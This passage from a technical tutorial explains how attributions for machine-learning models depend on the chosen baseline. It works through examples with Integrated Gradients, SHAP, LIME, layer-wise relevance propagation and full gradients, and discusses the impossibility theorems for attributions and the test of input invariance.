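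SHAP's Deep SHAP explainer for neural networks has the same setting, also on by default. It checks the residual between the sum of the attributions and its expected value, which is f(x) minus the average output over the background data. This doesn't test sum stability, because replacing the background data changes both the attributions and that average. The check can pass before and after the replacement even if the sum has changed greatly.

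Methods that sample points at random need a looser tolerance. GradientShap, as PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes it, adds noise to the input, draws a random baseline, measures the gradient at one random point between the two, and averages over many such samples. Captum returns a convergence delta for this method too. Without the added noise, one sample for the product x₁x₂ from the baseline (0, 0) gives a total of 12α, with α random between 0 and 1. The average over many samples is the correct total of 6, but the standard deviation is about 3.5 for one sample and 0.35 for the average of 100. A right-endpoint sum with 100 points is off by 0.06. SHAP's gradient explainer also samples points at random, and its attributions approach the correct sum only as the number of samples grows.

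### The variation of the total across baselines

If a method is complete, adding f(b) to its total gives f(x) at every baseline. The table applies this second check to the product x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The last column shows a method that is not complete, which multiplies the distances from the baseline by the gradient at the input.

| Baseline | f(b) | Correct total | Integrated Gradients, 10 right-endpoint steps | Distance times gradient at the input |
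|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6.6 | 12 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6.3 | 9 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 6 | 6.4 | 10 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 5.2 | 7 |

The first three baselines have the same output, so the differences between their totals of 6.6, 6.3 and 6.4 are integration errors, not evidence that Integrated Gradients has an unstable sum. The residual for this function is (2 − b₁)(3 − b₂)/m, which depends on both the baseline and m. With 100 steps, the three totals are 6.06, 6.03 and 6.04. Because a small residual at one baseline does not guarantee a small one at another, the user has to compute it for each.

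The method in the last column has no number of steps to increase. Adding f(b) to its totals gives 12, 9, 10 and 8, none of which equals the output of 6.

For any complete method with negligible residuals, the standard deviation of the totals equals that of f(b). A user can make the sum perfectly stable by choosing only baselines with equal outputs, so a stable sum is not a merit in itself. If the baselines have different outputs, a method whose total never changes cannot be complete. For example, if its attributions added up to 6 from all four baselines in the table, the total at (1, 1) would be too high by 1.

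Sum stability also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a classifier gives one baseline image a probability of 0.001 for "elephant" and another a probability of 0.00001. The totals differ by less than 0.001 on the probability scale but by 4.6 on the log-odds scale. Two baselines that both look neutral in probabilities can therefore give very different totals for the raw scores.

The same check works for a reference distribution. Lelièvre and Chen show that if a method averages its attributions over many baselines, the total is f(x) minus the average of the baseline outputs. The predicted change in the total between two reference distributions is the difference between their average outputs.

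### The split among equal-output baselines

The third check needs at least two equal-output baselines. Any increase in one feature's attribution must then come from decreases in others.

Consider the model f = x₁x₂ + 2.5x₃ + x₄ and the input (2, 3, 1, 1), where the output is 9.5. The output is 0 at both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives these attributions:

| Feature | From (1, 0, 0, 0) | From (0, 1, 0, 0) | Change |
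|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.5 | 4 | +2.5 |
| x₂ | 4.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| x₃ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| x₄ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

The simplest measure is the change in each feature's credit. Half the sum of the absolute changes is the amount of credit that moved. Here that is 2.5, or 26% of the total.

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the sizes of the attributions and compares only their order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For n features without ties, it equals

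ρ = 1 − 6 · Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. From (1, 0, 0, 0) the order is x₂, x₃, x₁, x₄, and from (0, 1, 0, 0) it is x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄. Two features each move by two places, so the sum of squares is 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Published figures may use a different scale. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, convert the correlation to (ρ + 1)/2, which would turn 0.2 into 0.6. On their scale, two unrelated rankings score about 0.5.

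Overlap of the top features is closer to how most people read an explanation. The Jaccard index divides the number of features that appear in both top-k lists by the number that appear in at least one. In the example, the top two features are x₂ and x₃ with one baseline and x₁ and x₃ with the other, so the index is 1/3. It is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 3, so anyone who reports an overlap should fix k before looking at the results.

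Rankings alone are not enough to test stability, because an attribution's size can change clearly while the rankings stay nearly identical. Patel showed this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, trained to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed and rounded everyone's age to one of 3, 5 or 10 values, both in the 120 cases to explain and in the background data. The median rank correlation between the original and new attributions never fell below 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three features was always 1. Yet KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by a median of 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between repeat runs on unchanged data. The experiment altered the inputs as well as the background, so it does not isolate baseline dependence.

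Two reference distributions can also have the same average output and still divide the total differently. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, explains that for Shapley values, the average output fixes only the starting point, where every feature has its reference value. Once some features have switched to their input values, the output depends on the reference values of the rest. For x₁x₂ and the input (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (3, 3), while an equal mixture of the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (2.75, 3.25), even though the average baseline output is 0 in both cases.

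### The full procedure

The three checks fit into one procedure:

1. Fix the model, the input, the method and the output scale.
2. Choose the baselines. Include the ones that a user might reasonably pick and at least two with the same output.
3. Run the model on the input and on every baseline, and record f(x) and each f(b).
4. Compute the attributions from every baseline, add them up, and calculate each residual. If a residual is large, multiply the number of steps or samples by ten and try again.
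5. Take one baseline b₀ as the starting point. For every other baseline b, subtract the predicted change, f(b₀) − f(b), from the observed change in the total. The remainder should be close to zero.
6. Repeat the runs with the same baseline and different random seeds, the numbers that determine a computer's random choices. Record how much each attribution changes.
7. Compare the splits among the equal-output baselines, and set the differences against the changes between repeat runs.

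For images, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* offers several candidates for step 2 besides a single colour, including a blurred copy of the photograph, random noise, and the valid image farthest from the photograph in pixel values. The model's outputs for these will rarely be exactly equal, so the user usually has to search for an equal-output pair.

One way to find such a pair is to take one point where the output is too low and another where it is too high, then repeatedly halve the line between them to close in on a point with the desired output. This works for any continuous model, because its output takes every intermediate value along the line. The point it finds may be unlike any real input. Hentschel instead selects real observations whose predictions are close to a target. For a set of a fixed size, the method starts with the nearest predictions and shifts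 the selection until their average is as close to the target as possible. The remaining gap is worth reporting, because the totals will still differ by about that much.

Step 6 matters most for methods that sample. With Baseline Shapley, each random order for the product x₁x₂ from (0, 0) gives x₁ either 0 or 6. The standard deviation of x₁'s average attribution is 1.5 with four orders and 0.3 with a hundred. Moving the baseline to (1, 0) lowers the exact attribution by 1.5, so a user with four orders could easily mistake noise for an effect of the baseline, or miss the effect. Integrated Gradients is deterministic once the baseline and the points are fixed, so it is more useful to repeat it with more points.

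Patel's results for LIME show how repeat runs can change a conclusion. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs near an input. Rounding age to five equally spaced values changed LIME's number for age by a median of 0.0013, but two runs on unchanged data differed by 0.0023. Someone comparing two single LIME runs could not have told the effect of rounding from noise.

The rounding may still have had an effect. Patel used the same random seeds before and after the rounding but different seeds for the repeat runs. Shared seeds remove much of the noise from a comparison, so they can reveal a real change that is smaller than the usual difference between runs. In a test of baselines, it makes sense to share seeds when estimating the effect and to report the noise separately, since most users will run the method only once.

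### What the results point to

The combination of results usually narrows down the cause.

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The residual shrinks as the number of steps grows | Too few integration steps | Add steps until the residual is negligible |
| The residual settles at a value other than zero | A method that is not complete, or a comparison of the wrong outputs | Check the output scale and row order, then the definition of the method |
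| The total changes, but the total plus f(b) always equals f(x) | Baselines with different outputs, at least one of them informative | Look at what the model predicts for each baseline |
| The total stays the same, but the split changes by more than it does between repeat runs | True baseline dependence | Decide which comparison the user needs, or report both |
| The split changes by no more than it does between repeat runs | Sampling noise, which may hide a small effect | Add samples or share seeds |

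A baseline has an informative output if the model gives a definite answer for it. For example, an all-zero patient record might get a high risk score. Attributions for a high-risk patient would then correctly add up to almost zero, because they sum to the difference between two high scores, but few doctors would want that comparison.

A residual that more steps cannot remove may also come from the model, because the completeness proof for Integrated Gradients requires a continuous output. Suppose f is 0 below x = ½ and 1 above it. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so Integrated Gradients returns a total of 0 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The outputs differ by 1, so the residual is 1 however many steps the user adds.

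Several of these causes can occur together, and following the steps in order helps to separate them. Large residuals can make the totals from equal-output baselines differ, as in the example with 10 steps, and they also distort the split. It is therefore best to address the residuals first, then the differences in f(b), and only then interpret the split.

### Other kinds of stability

Most research on the stability of attributions changes the input and keeps the baseline fixed. The benchmark of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rotates, shifts, brightens, compresses or adds noise to photographs, and compares the attributions before and after. It keeps only pairs for which the model's top label stays the same. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average Jaccard index for the top 100 values was 0.06 for Integrated Gradients, or about 11 shared values out of 100. Grad-CAM,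 which highlights coarse regions using a late layer of the network, reached 0.31, or about 48 shared values.

These figures do not measure baseline dependence, since Integrated Gradients used an all-zero baseline throughout. Attributions that are stable when the input changes can still depend on the baseline. For f = x₁ + x₂, a tiny change in the input causes an equally tiny change in the attributions, but moving the baseline from (0, 2) to (2, 0) changed the attribution of x₂ from −1 to 1. The benchmark's filter does not keep the total fixed either, because a model's score for a label can change while that label remains its top prediction. Some of the measured instability is expected, because the benchmark compares the maps pixel by pixel, which lowers the score of a map that correctly follows a rotated object.

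Certified stability concerns a selected set of features. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep the quarter of features with the highest attributions and set the rest to zero. They then restore up to r of the missing features at random and record whether the model's label stays the same. The stability rate is the probability that the label stays the same. Estimating it to within ε with at least 1 − δ confidence takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, which is 150 for an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence. The guarantee holds for any model and any attribution method.

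For image classifiers, Jin and colleagues found higher stability rates for features that LIME and SHAP selected than for those from gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients. The differences were less clear for RoBERTa, a language model. The attributions affect the rate only by determining which features are selected, so two baselines that put the same features in the top quarter get the same rate even if their totals are far apart.

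## What a correct sum does not show

A rule that gives feature 1 all of f(x) − f(b) and every other feature zero is complete for every model, input and baseline. In the rent model, it credits floor area with all 260 euros of the difference between the new flat and the tenant's present one. Swapping the floor area and distance columns in the data would give distance all 260 euros instead.

This rule would get a perfect result in the tests above. Its residual is always zero, its total changes by exactly f(b) − f(c), and repeat runs agree. It also passes the check on the split, because equal-output baselines share the same f(b) and so produce identical attributions. Integrated Gradients, by contrast, gave attributions ranging from (1.5, 4.5) to (4, 2) for the product x₁x₂. A stable split is therefore no better evidence of a good attribution than a stable sum.

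### Properties that exclude the arbitrary rule

The rule violates sensitivity because it gives feature 1 the entire difference f(x) − f(b) even when the output depends only on x₂, in which case feature 1 should get zero. It also violates symmetry. For the model x₁ + x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the features are interchangeable and should get (1, 1), but the rule returns (2, 0). The rule does satisfy linearity, because when two models are added, their differences f(x) − f(b) also add.

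Each of these properties is needed, since dropping any one of them lets another arbitrary rule back in:

| Rule | Complete | Sensitivity | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to feature 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Equal shares for all features | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Equal shares for the features that the model uses | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Switching the features in one fixed order | yes | yes | yes | no |
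| Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Attributions can be odd even in the last row. For example, the function 0.01 · sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are equal, so the gradient is 100 for x₁ and −100 for x₂ along the whole line. Integrated Gradients therefore returns (100, −100), which correctly sums to 0. Baseline Shapley returns about (−0.003, 0.003).

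Attributions with a correct sum can also describe the model accurately but mislead readers about the world. Suppose a thermometer's own electronics warm it by an amount unrelated to the weather, and a second sensor measures that warming. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the outdoor temperature. For readings of 17 and 2 and a baseline of zero, the attributions are 17 and −2. The second reading is a suppressor variable, meaning that the model uses it even though it has no statistical association with the outdoor temperature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give such variables non-zero importance. The −2 is a fair description of the model's arithmetic, since the model needs the second reading, but it would mislead someone looking for what predicts the weather.

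### The impossibility theorems

People often read an attribution as a guide to what the model would do if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, show how badly this can go. Their argument has five premises:

1. The method is complete.
2. The method is linear in a special sense. In an additive model, each feature gets what the method would give to that feature's own function in a model by itself. Everything-to-feature-1 fails this condition, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet it.
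3. The user fixes the baseline or reference distribution before the model, and at least part of it lies outside the neighbourhood of x that interests her.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near x leaves its outputs elsewhere largely open. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
5. The user infers the model's behaviour near x from the attributions.

Suppose a user must decide whether the output rises or falls with feature j near x. A decision rule, possibly randomized, turns the attributions into an answer. Its guaranteed success on rising models is the lowest probability, over all rising models in the class, that it answers "rises". Its guaranteed success on falling models is defined the same way for the answer "falls". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these two probabilities add up to at most 1 for every decision rule, which is the sum a user gets by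 ignoring the attributions and tossing a coin (½ + ½).

An example with one feature is enough to show why. The input is 2, the baseline is 0, and the neighbourhood is the interval from 1.5 to 2.5. The three models below consist of straight pieces that meet at 1.5.

| Model | Output at 0 | at 1.5 | at 2 | at 2.5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
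| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By completeness, the attribution is 1 in all three cases. If a user who sees a 1 answers "rises" with probability p, she is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p. Adding the same function of other features to each model does not change this, because premise 2 keeps the attributions identical. The models are also very simple. Each can be written as a network with two hidden units, max(0, t) and max(0, t − 1.5), and they differ only in their output weights, which are (⅓, ⅔), (1, −2) and (⅔, −⅔).

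This is a worst-case guarantee over a class of models. Attributions for a given trained network need not be random, but the user cannot tell from the attributions alone whether they are misleading for her network.

The theorems concern what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey summarise the work as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

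A correct attribution can mislead when it is used for recourse, which means advice on how to get a better decision. Suppose the feature is a loan applicant's existing debt in units of €10,000, and the falling model gives her approval score. A record of repaying moderate debts helps, but debt beyond €15,000 hurts. She owes €20,000 and gets an attribution of +1, which is correct because her score is 1 higher than it would be with no debt. If she takes this as advice to borrow more and adds €5,000 of debt, her score drops from 1 to 0.5.

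A model may rely on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's logo on an X-ray, that has nothing to do with the task. The size of the feature's attribution doesn't establish whether the model responds to the feature near x. For the flat model, the attribution is 1, although changing the feature within the neighbourhood doesn't affect the output. For a model with outputs of 0, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 at the four points in the table, the attribution is zero, although the output rises steadily near x.

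### Why another baseline does not help

Moving the baseline from 0 to 1 seems to solve the problem in the table. The rising, falling and flat models output ⅓, 1 and ⅔ at the new baseline, so their attributions become ⅔, 0 and ⅓, and a user could tell the models apart.

But the new baseline also fails to distinguish some pairs of models. Suppose two models both stay at 0 until 1. One then rises to 0.5 at 1.5 and keeps rising, while the other rises to 1.5 at 1.5 and then falls, so that both reach 1 at the input. Both models have an attribution of 1 from either baseline, so reporting both attributions doesn't distinguish them. The same construction works for any finite list of baselines outside the neighbourhood, since a model can be 0 at all of them and still vary in any way near x.

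Premise 3 does not cover baselines inside the neighbourhood. From a baseline of 1.9, the attributions for the rising, falling and flat models are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, all with the correct sign. At that distance, the attribution does little more than measure the slope, which the gradient at the input gives directly as 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, which is not a complete method, can succeed at local tasks where complete and linear methods fail.

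A user could also choose the baseline after studying the model. But she would have to know how the model behaves between x and a distant baseline to know that the baseline reliably indicates the slope at x, and with that knowledge she would hardly need the attribution.

### The gradient and a remainder

The models in the table mislead because they bend between the baseline and the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how far a method can depart from the gradient when a model bends only a little. For a twice-differentiable model and any method that is complete, sensitive and linear in the ordinary sense, they prove that

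a = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − b) + a(R).

Here ∇f(x₀) is the gradient at a freely chosen point x₀, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and a(R) is the method's attribution for a remainder function R.

The proof splits the model into a constant, a linear function and a remainder R, which is the error of the linear approximation around x₀. By linearity, the attributions of the three parts can be computed separately and added. By sensitivity, the constant gets zero attribution. The linear part gets slope times distance, as every linear model does under these properties, and the remaining attribution is a(R).

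To bound the remainder, Taimeskhanov and Garreau restrict the inputs to values between 0 and 1. They also assume that if two models never differ by more than η, their attributions differ by at most L · η, for some constant L. The length of a(R) is then at most L · d · M/2, where d is the number of features and M is the model's largest curvature, measured by the matrix of its second derivatives.

Integrated Gradients can violate that premise. The sine function above never differs from the zero function by more than 0.01, but its attributions are ±100, and making the waves smaller and faster pushes them up without limit. A direct calculation still gives a curvature bound for this method. At a fraction α of the way to x, the gradient differs from the gradient at x by at most M(1 − α) times the distance between x and b. Averaging over the line gives

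|IGᵢ − ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − bᵢ)| ≤ ½ · M · |xᵢ − bᵢ| · ‖x − b‖,

where ‖x − b‖ is the straight-line distance. For the sine function M is about two million, so there is plenty of room for attributions of 100.

Attributions can depend heavily on the baseline even when the model is nearly linear. Moving the baseline from b to c changes them by roughly ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (b − c). Low curvature makes this change predictable but doesn't limit its size.

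Take f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ and the input (0.8, 0.6). Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley agree on this function:

| Baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.424 | 1.224 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.909 | 1.239 |
| Exact change | −1.515 | +0.015 |
| Change predicted from the gradient at the input | −1.530 | 0 |

The attribution of x₁ falls by more than 60%, and the gradient predicts the change to within 0.015. In a linear model the prediction is exact, but the change can still be large enough to reverse an attribution's sign, as it did for x₁ + x₂.

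Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that their theorem extends to networks with kinks, by smoothing each kink slightly and then letting the smoothing shrink. But the curvature at a smoothed kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound becomes too loose to be useful for the networks people most often want to explain. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also suggest that known faults of multiplying the gradient by the input, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images, may carry over to all methods with these properties. That is plausible where the remainder is small, but the theorem doesn't establish it for a strongly curved model.

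### Ways around the theorems

The theorems concern particular uses of attributions, and someone with a different use can reject premise 5. *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends that users choose references to fit a question of the form "why this output and not that one?". For the applicant, +1 is then an exact answer, because her score is 1 higher than it would be with no debt. This reply works only for that question and gives her no information about borrowing €5,000 more. When features interact, the total still answers her question, but how it is split among the features depends on the method. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is stricter and advises against these explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

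The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more pragmatic defence, arguing for using imperfect methods whenever they do more good than harm. It notes that if a model is additive, plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's values reproduces the model's curve for that feature. Such a plot would distinguish the rising model from the falling one. The theorems don't rule this out because they assume a user who has attributions for only one input, while the plot uses attributions for many. The post concedes that interactions make the plots harder to interpret, and that nobody can realistically measure the net benefit across all applications.

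Restricting the class of models removes premise 4. With a known limit on curvature, the bound for Integrated Gradients becomes a usable test, because an attribution larger in size than the bound's right-hand side must have the same sign as slope times distance. For f = t(4 − t), which has a curvature of 2, the attribution of the input 3 is +3 from a baseline of 0. The right-hand side is 9, so the test gives no guarantee, and the slope at 3 is −2, opposite in sign to the attribution. From a baseline of 2.5, the attribution is −0.75 and the right-hand side is 0.25, so the user can conclude that the output is falling at 3.

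Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much simplicity this route requires. They start with all the models in a class that agree with the known prediction, and then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels. By this standard:

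- SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and also for additive models built from such trees.
- SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample points.
- The gradient is uninformative for differentiable functions in general. It becomes informative if both the slopes and the rate at which they change have known limits, and a limit on the slopes alone is not enough.

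SHAP values at x depend only on the average output and on outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x. A deep tree can fit any sample using regions small enough to avoid all those points, so the SHAP values don't constrain how it fits the sample. Even additive models, on which the blog post relies, therefore have this problem when a user has only one explanation and no limit on how jagged the curves may be.

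The positive result for shallow trees is weaker than it sounds, because any reduction in the ability to fit random labels counts as informative. The argument also uses only the SHAP total, not how it is divided among the features. The prediction and the SHAP total together give the model's average output, and a shallow tree with a known average is less able to fit random labels. The arbitrary rule of giving the whole total to feature 1 would give the same average, so it is informative for shallow trees too.

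The theorems don't apply to direct queries of the model, because these don't use attributions. Running the three models in the table at 1.5 and 2.5 shows which one rises, which falls and which stays flat. Two runs per model are enough because each is linear within the neighbourhood. Less regular models need more runs, and the user must first choose which feature, direction and neighbourhood to ask about.

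## Methods that fix a baseline without asking for one

Some attribution methods take only a model and an input, with no setting for a baseline, and return one number per feature. Higgs and colleagues call these implicit-baseline methods because the formula determines the baseline. That baseline is usually an input in which every feature is zero, and what zero means depends on how the data were coded.

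### Gradient × input

Gradient × input multiplies each feature's value by its gradient at the input:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Gradient × input multiplies each feature's distance from a baseline of zero by its gradient. As Higgs and colleagues explain, a first-order Taylor expansion around x shows that these attributions sum to approximately f(x) − f(0). The approximation can be poor. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), the attributions sum to 12, while f(x) − f(0) is 6.

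Many networks consist of ReLU units, which return max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant called the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that gradient × input adds up to exactly f(x) if all the biases in such a network are zero. Doubling the input then doubles the output, so the output changes at a constant rate along the line from zero to x. The gradient is also constant along that line, which makes gradient × input equal to Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline.

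Plain gradients use no baseline and are not complete. In the rent model, they are 20 euros per square metre and −30 euros per kilometre. Adding these makes no sense because their units differ.

Preprocessing can change the implicit baseline without anyone noticing. Analysts often standardise features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that zero stands for the average value. Suppose the average flat in the rent data has 60 square metres and lies 5 kilometres from the centre. For the flat with 50 square metres at 4 kilometres, gradient × input gave 1,000 for area and −120 for distance in the original units. After standardising, it gives 20 × (50 − 60) = −200 for area and −30 × (4 − 5) = 30 for distance, although the estimated rent is still 880. The standard deviations cancel because dividing a feature by a number multiplies its weight by the same number.

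### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until the features hold all of it. The amount that a unit holds is its relevance. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give a common propagation rule, the ε-rule:

Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ.

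Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit k in the later layer, zⱼₖ is unit j's value times the weight of its connection to k, and zₖ is the sum of these products over all j. The small positive number ε prevents division by a number close to zero.

Suppose a network has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and outputs h₁ + 2h₂. Let the input be (2, 3) and ε = 0.

1. Run the network forwards. The hidden values are h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 5 + 2 = 7.
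2. Divide the 7 between the hidden units in proportion to their contributions. The first gets 5 and the second gets 2.
3. Divide the first unit's 5 between the features. They contributed 2 and 3 to it, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 3.
4. Divide the second unit's 2. The features contributed 4 and −3, which add up to 1, so x₁ gets 4/1 × 2 = 8 and x₂ gets −3/1 × 2 = −6.
5. Add up each feature's relevance. The attributions are 10 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, with a total of 7.

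The gradient at this input is (5, −1), so gradient × input also returns (10, −3). The ε-rule approximates gradient × input in ReLU networks and has the same implicit baseline of zero. With ε = 0.1, the attributions shrink to about 9.1 and −2.5, and the total falls to 6.6. Biases can also absorb relevance, which never reaches the features.

Another rule, α1β0, passes relevance back only along positive contributions. In step 4, x₁ gets all 2 units of relevance and x₂ gets none, so the attributions become (4, 3). The total is still 7, but x₂'s attribution has changed sign.

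Higgs and colleagues explain this as a change of reference. Each rule implicitly compares a unit's inputs with a point where the unit's output is zero. When ε is small, the ε-rule shrinks all the inputs towards zero, while the α1β0 rule shrinks only those that contribute positively. For h₂, the α1β0 rule lowers x₁ from 2 to 1.5 and leaves x₂ at 3, because 2 × 1.5 − 3 = 0. For h₁, it lowers both features to zero. The reference value of x₁ is therefore 1.5 for h₂ and 0 for h₁, so no single input serves as the baseline for the whole network.

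Like DeepLIFT, LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. You et al. consider the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) and a rule that splits relevance equally between two factors. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the attributions are (6, 6, 12). If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they are (12, 6, 6). Both sum to the output, 24. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (8, 8, 8) for both networks. This matters in practice because the attention layers of transformers contain such products.

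### Implicit baselines in a chaotic system

Higgs and colleagues test these methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos in weather science. They trained a network to predict the three variables a short time ahead. In the original coordinates, gradient × input would explain forecasts as departures from the all-zero state, an unstable equilibrium that the system never normally visits. With standardised inputs, the implicit baseline is the average state, which is easier to interpret, although the system may never reach that state either.

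At 500 states, signed attributions from gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with those from LRP under the ε-rule, and the same under the γ-rule, which gives positive contributions extra weight but keeps negative ones. Under the α1β0 rule, which discards negative contributions, the correlation was only 0.68. Discarding them is a poor fit for forecasting, where opposing influences often balance.

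Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could also calculate reference explanations without the network. They used the exact derivatives of the physical system in three ways: alone, multiplied by the state, and averaged along a path from a baseline. Excluding the α1β0 rule, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built in the same way, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with mismatched references. Even perfect knowledge of the system therefore does not single out one correct set of attributions, and a forecaster who picks gradient × input because it has no settings is still choosing what to compare the input with.

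### Full gradients

Gradient × input gives no credit for the saturating function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, where the output is 1 but the gradient is zero. Instead of introducing a baseline, Srinivas and Fleuret assign the missing credit to the network's biases. For a ReLU network with biases βₖ, they prove that

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ βₖ · ∂f/∂βₖ.

The proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. With these inputs added, the network has no biases, so the earlier result for networks without biases applies.

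The saturating function has two biases, the 1 outside the maximum and the 1 inside it. At x = 2 the maximum is zero and stays zero if the inner bias changes slightly, so the inner bias's attribution is zero. Raising the outer bias raises the output by the same amount, so its attribution is the derivative times the bias, 1 × 1 = 1. The attributions add up to f(x), with no baseline output to subtract. The proof that attributions to features alone cannot always add up to f(x) still holds, because this method also attributes output to biases. For a constant model, it attributes the whole output to a bias.

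Srinivas and Fleuret also include the biases because a linear function of D features has D weights and an offset, so a map with D numbers cannot record all of it. Their example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The larger attribution shifts from x₂ to x₁, although the function is 3x₁ + x₂ at all three inputs. Full gradients report the slopes separately and attribute the rest of the output to the biases.

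Zero still affects how the credit is divided. In the original units, the rent model has no bias, and its feature terms are 1,000 and −120. After standardising, the bias is 1,050, the average flat's rent, and the feature terms are −200 and 30. Both versions add up to 880, but standardising has moved credit between the features and the bias.

For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the input and bias terms into one map, called FullGrad. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, the bias terms have positions and can be drawn as maps. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each map, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds the maps together. These steps make the picture easier to read, but its values no longer sum exactly to the network's output. The map also omits biases in layers without positions.

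The exact formula needs adjustments for other architectures, where any part of the output that the gradients don't account for counts as an additional bias. *LibraGrad* (2024) addresses vision transformers, in which the gradient calculation no longer gives a complete decomposition. It removes or rescales some of the backward gradient paths, which provably restores completeness in the full-gradient sense without changing the network's predictions.

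### Two networks with identical predictions

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed a test based on the arbitrariness of zero. The test, called input invariance, requires attributions to stay the same when the inputs are recoded without changing the model's predictions.

They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and classified 98.3% of test images correctly. The second network was a copy for pixel values from −1 to 0. To get from one coding to the other, one adds the same vector m to every image, here −1 for each pixel. The copy has the same weights, but each unit in its first layer has the bias

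b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm,

where w holds the unit's weights and b₁ is its original bias. (These b's are biases, not baselines.) For a recoded image x + m, the unit computes

wᵀ(x + m) + b₁ − wᵀm = wᵀx + b₁,

which is what the original unit computes for x. Everything after that is identical too, so the two networks give the same prediction for every digit.

Plain gradients produced identical maps for both networks, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which look for the input patterns that excite a network's units. All three depend on the weights, which the recoding doesn't change. The other methods measure from a reference point, and their results depended on which one was used. One of them, deep Taylor decomposition, passes relevance backwards as LRP does but allows different reference points.

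| Method | Reference | Maps after adding −1 everywhere | Maps after adding a checkered pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Zero, implicit | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients | Zero vector | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients | Black image | Identical | Different |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Zero, equivalent to LRP | Different | Different |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | PatternAttribution | Identical | Identical |

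SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image, passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

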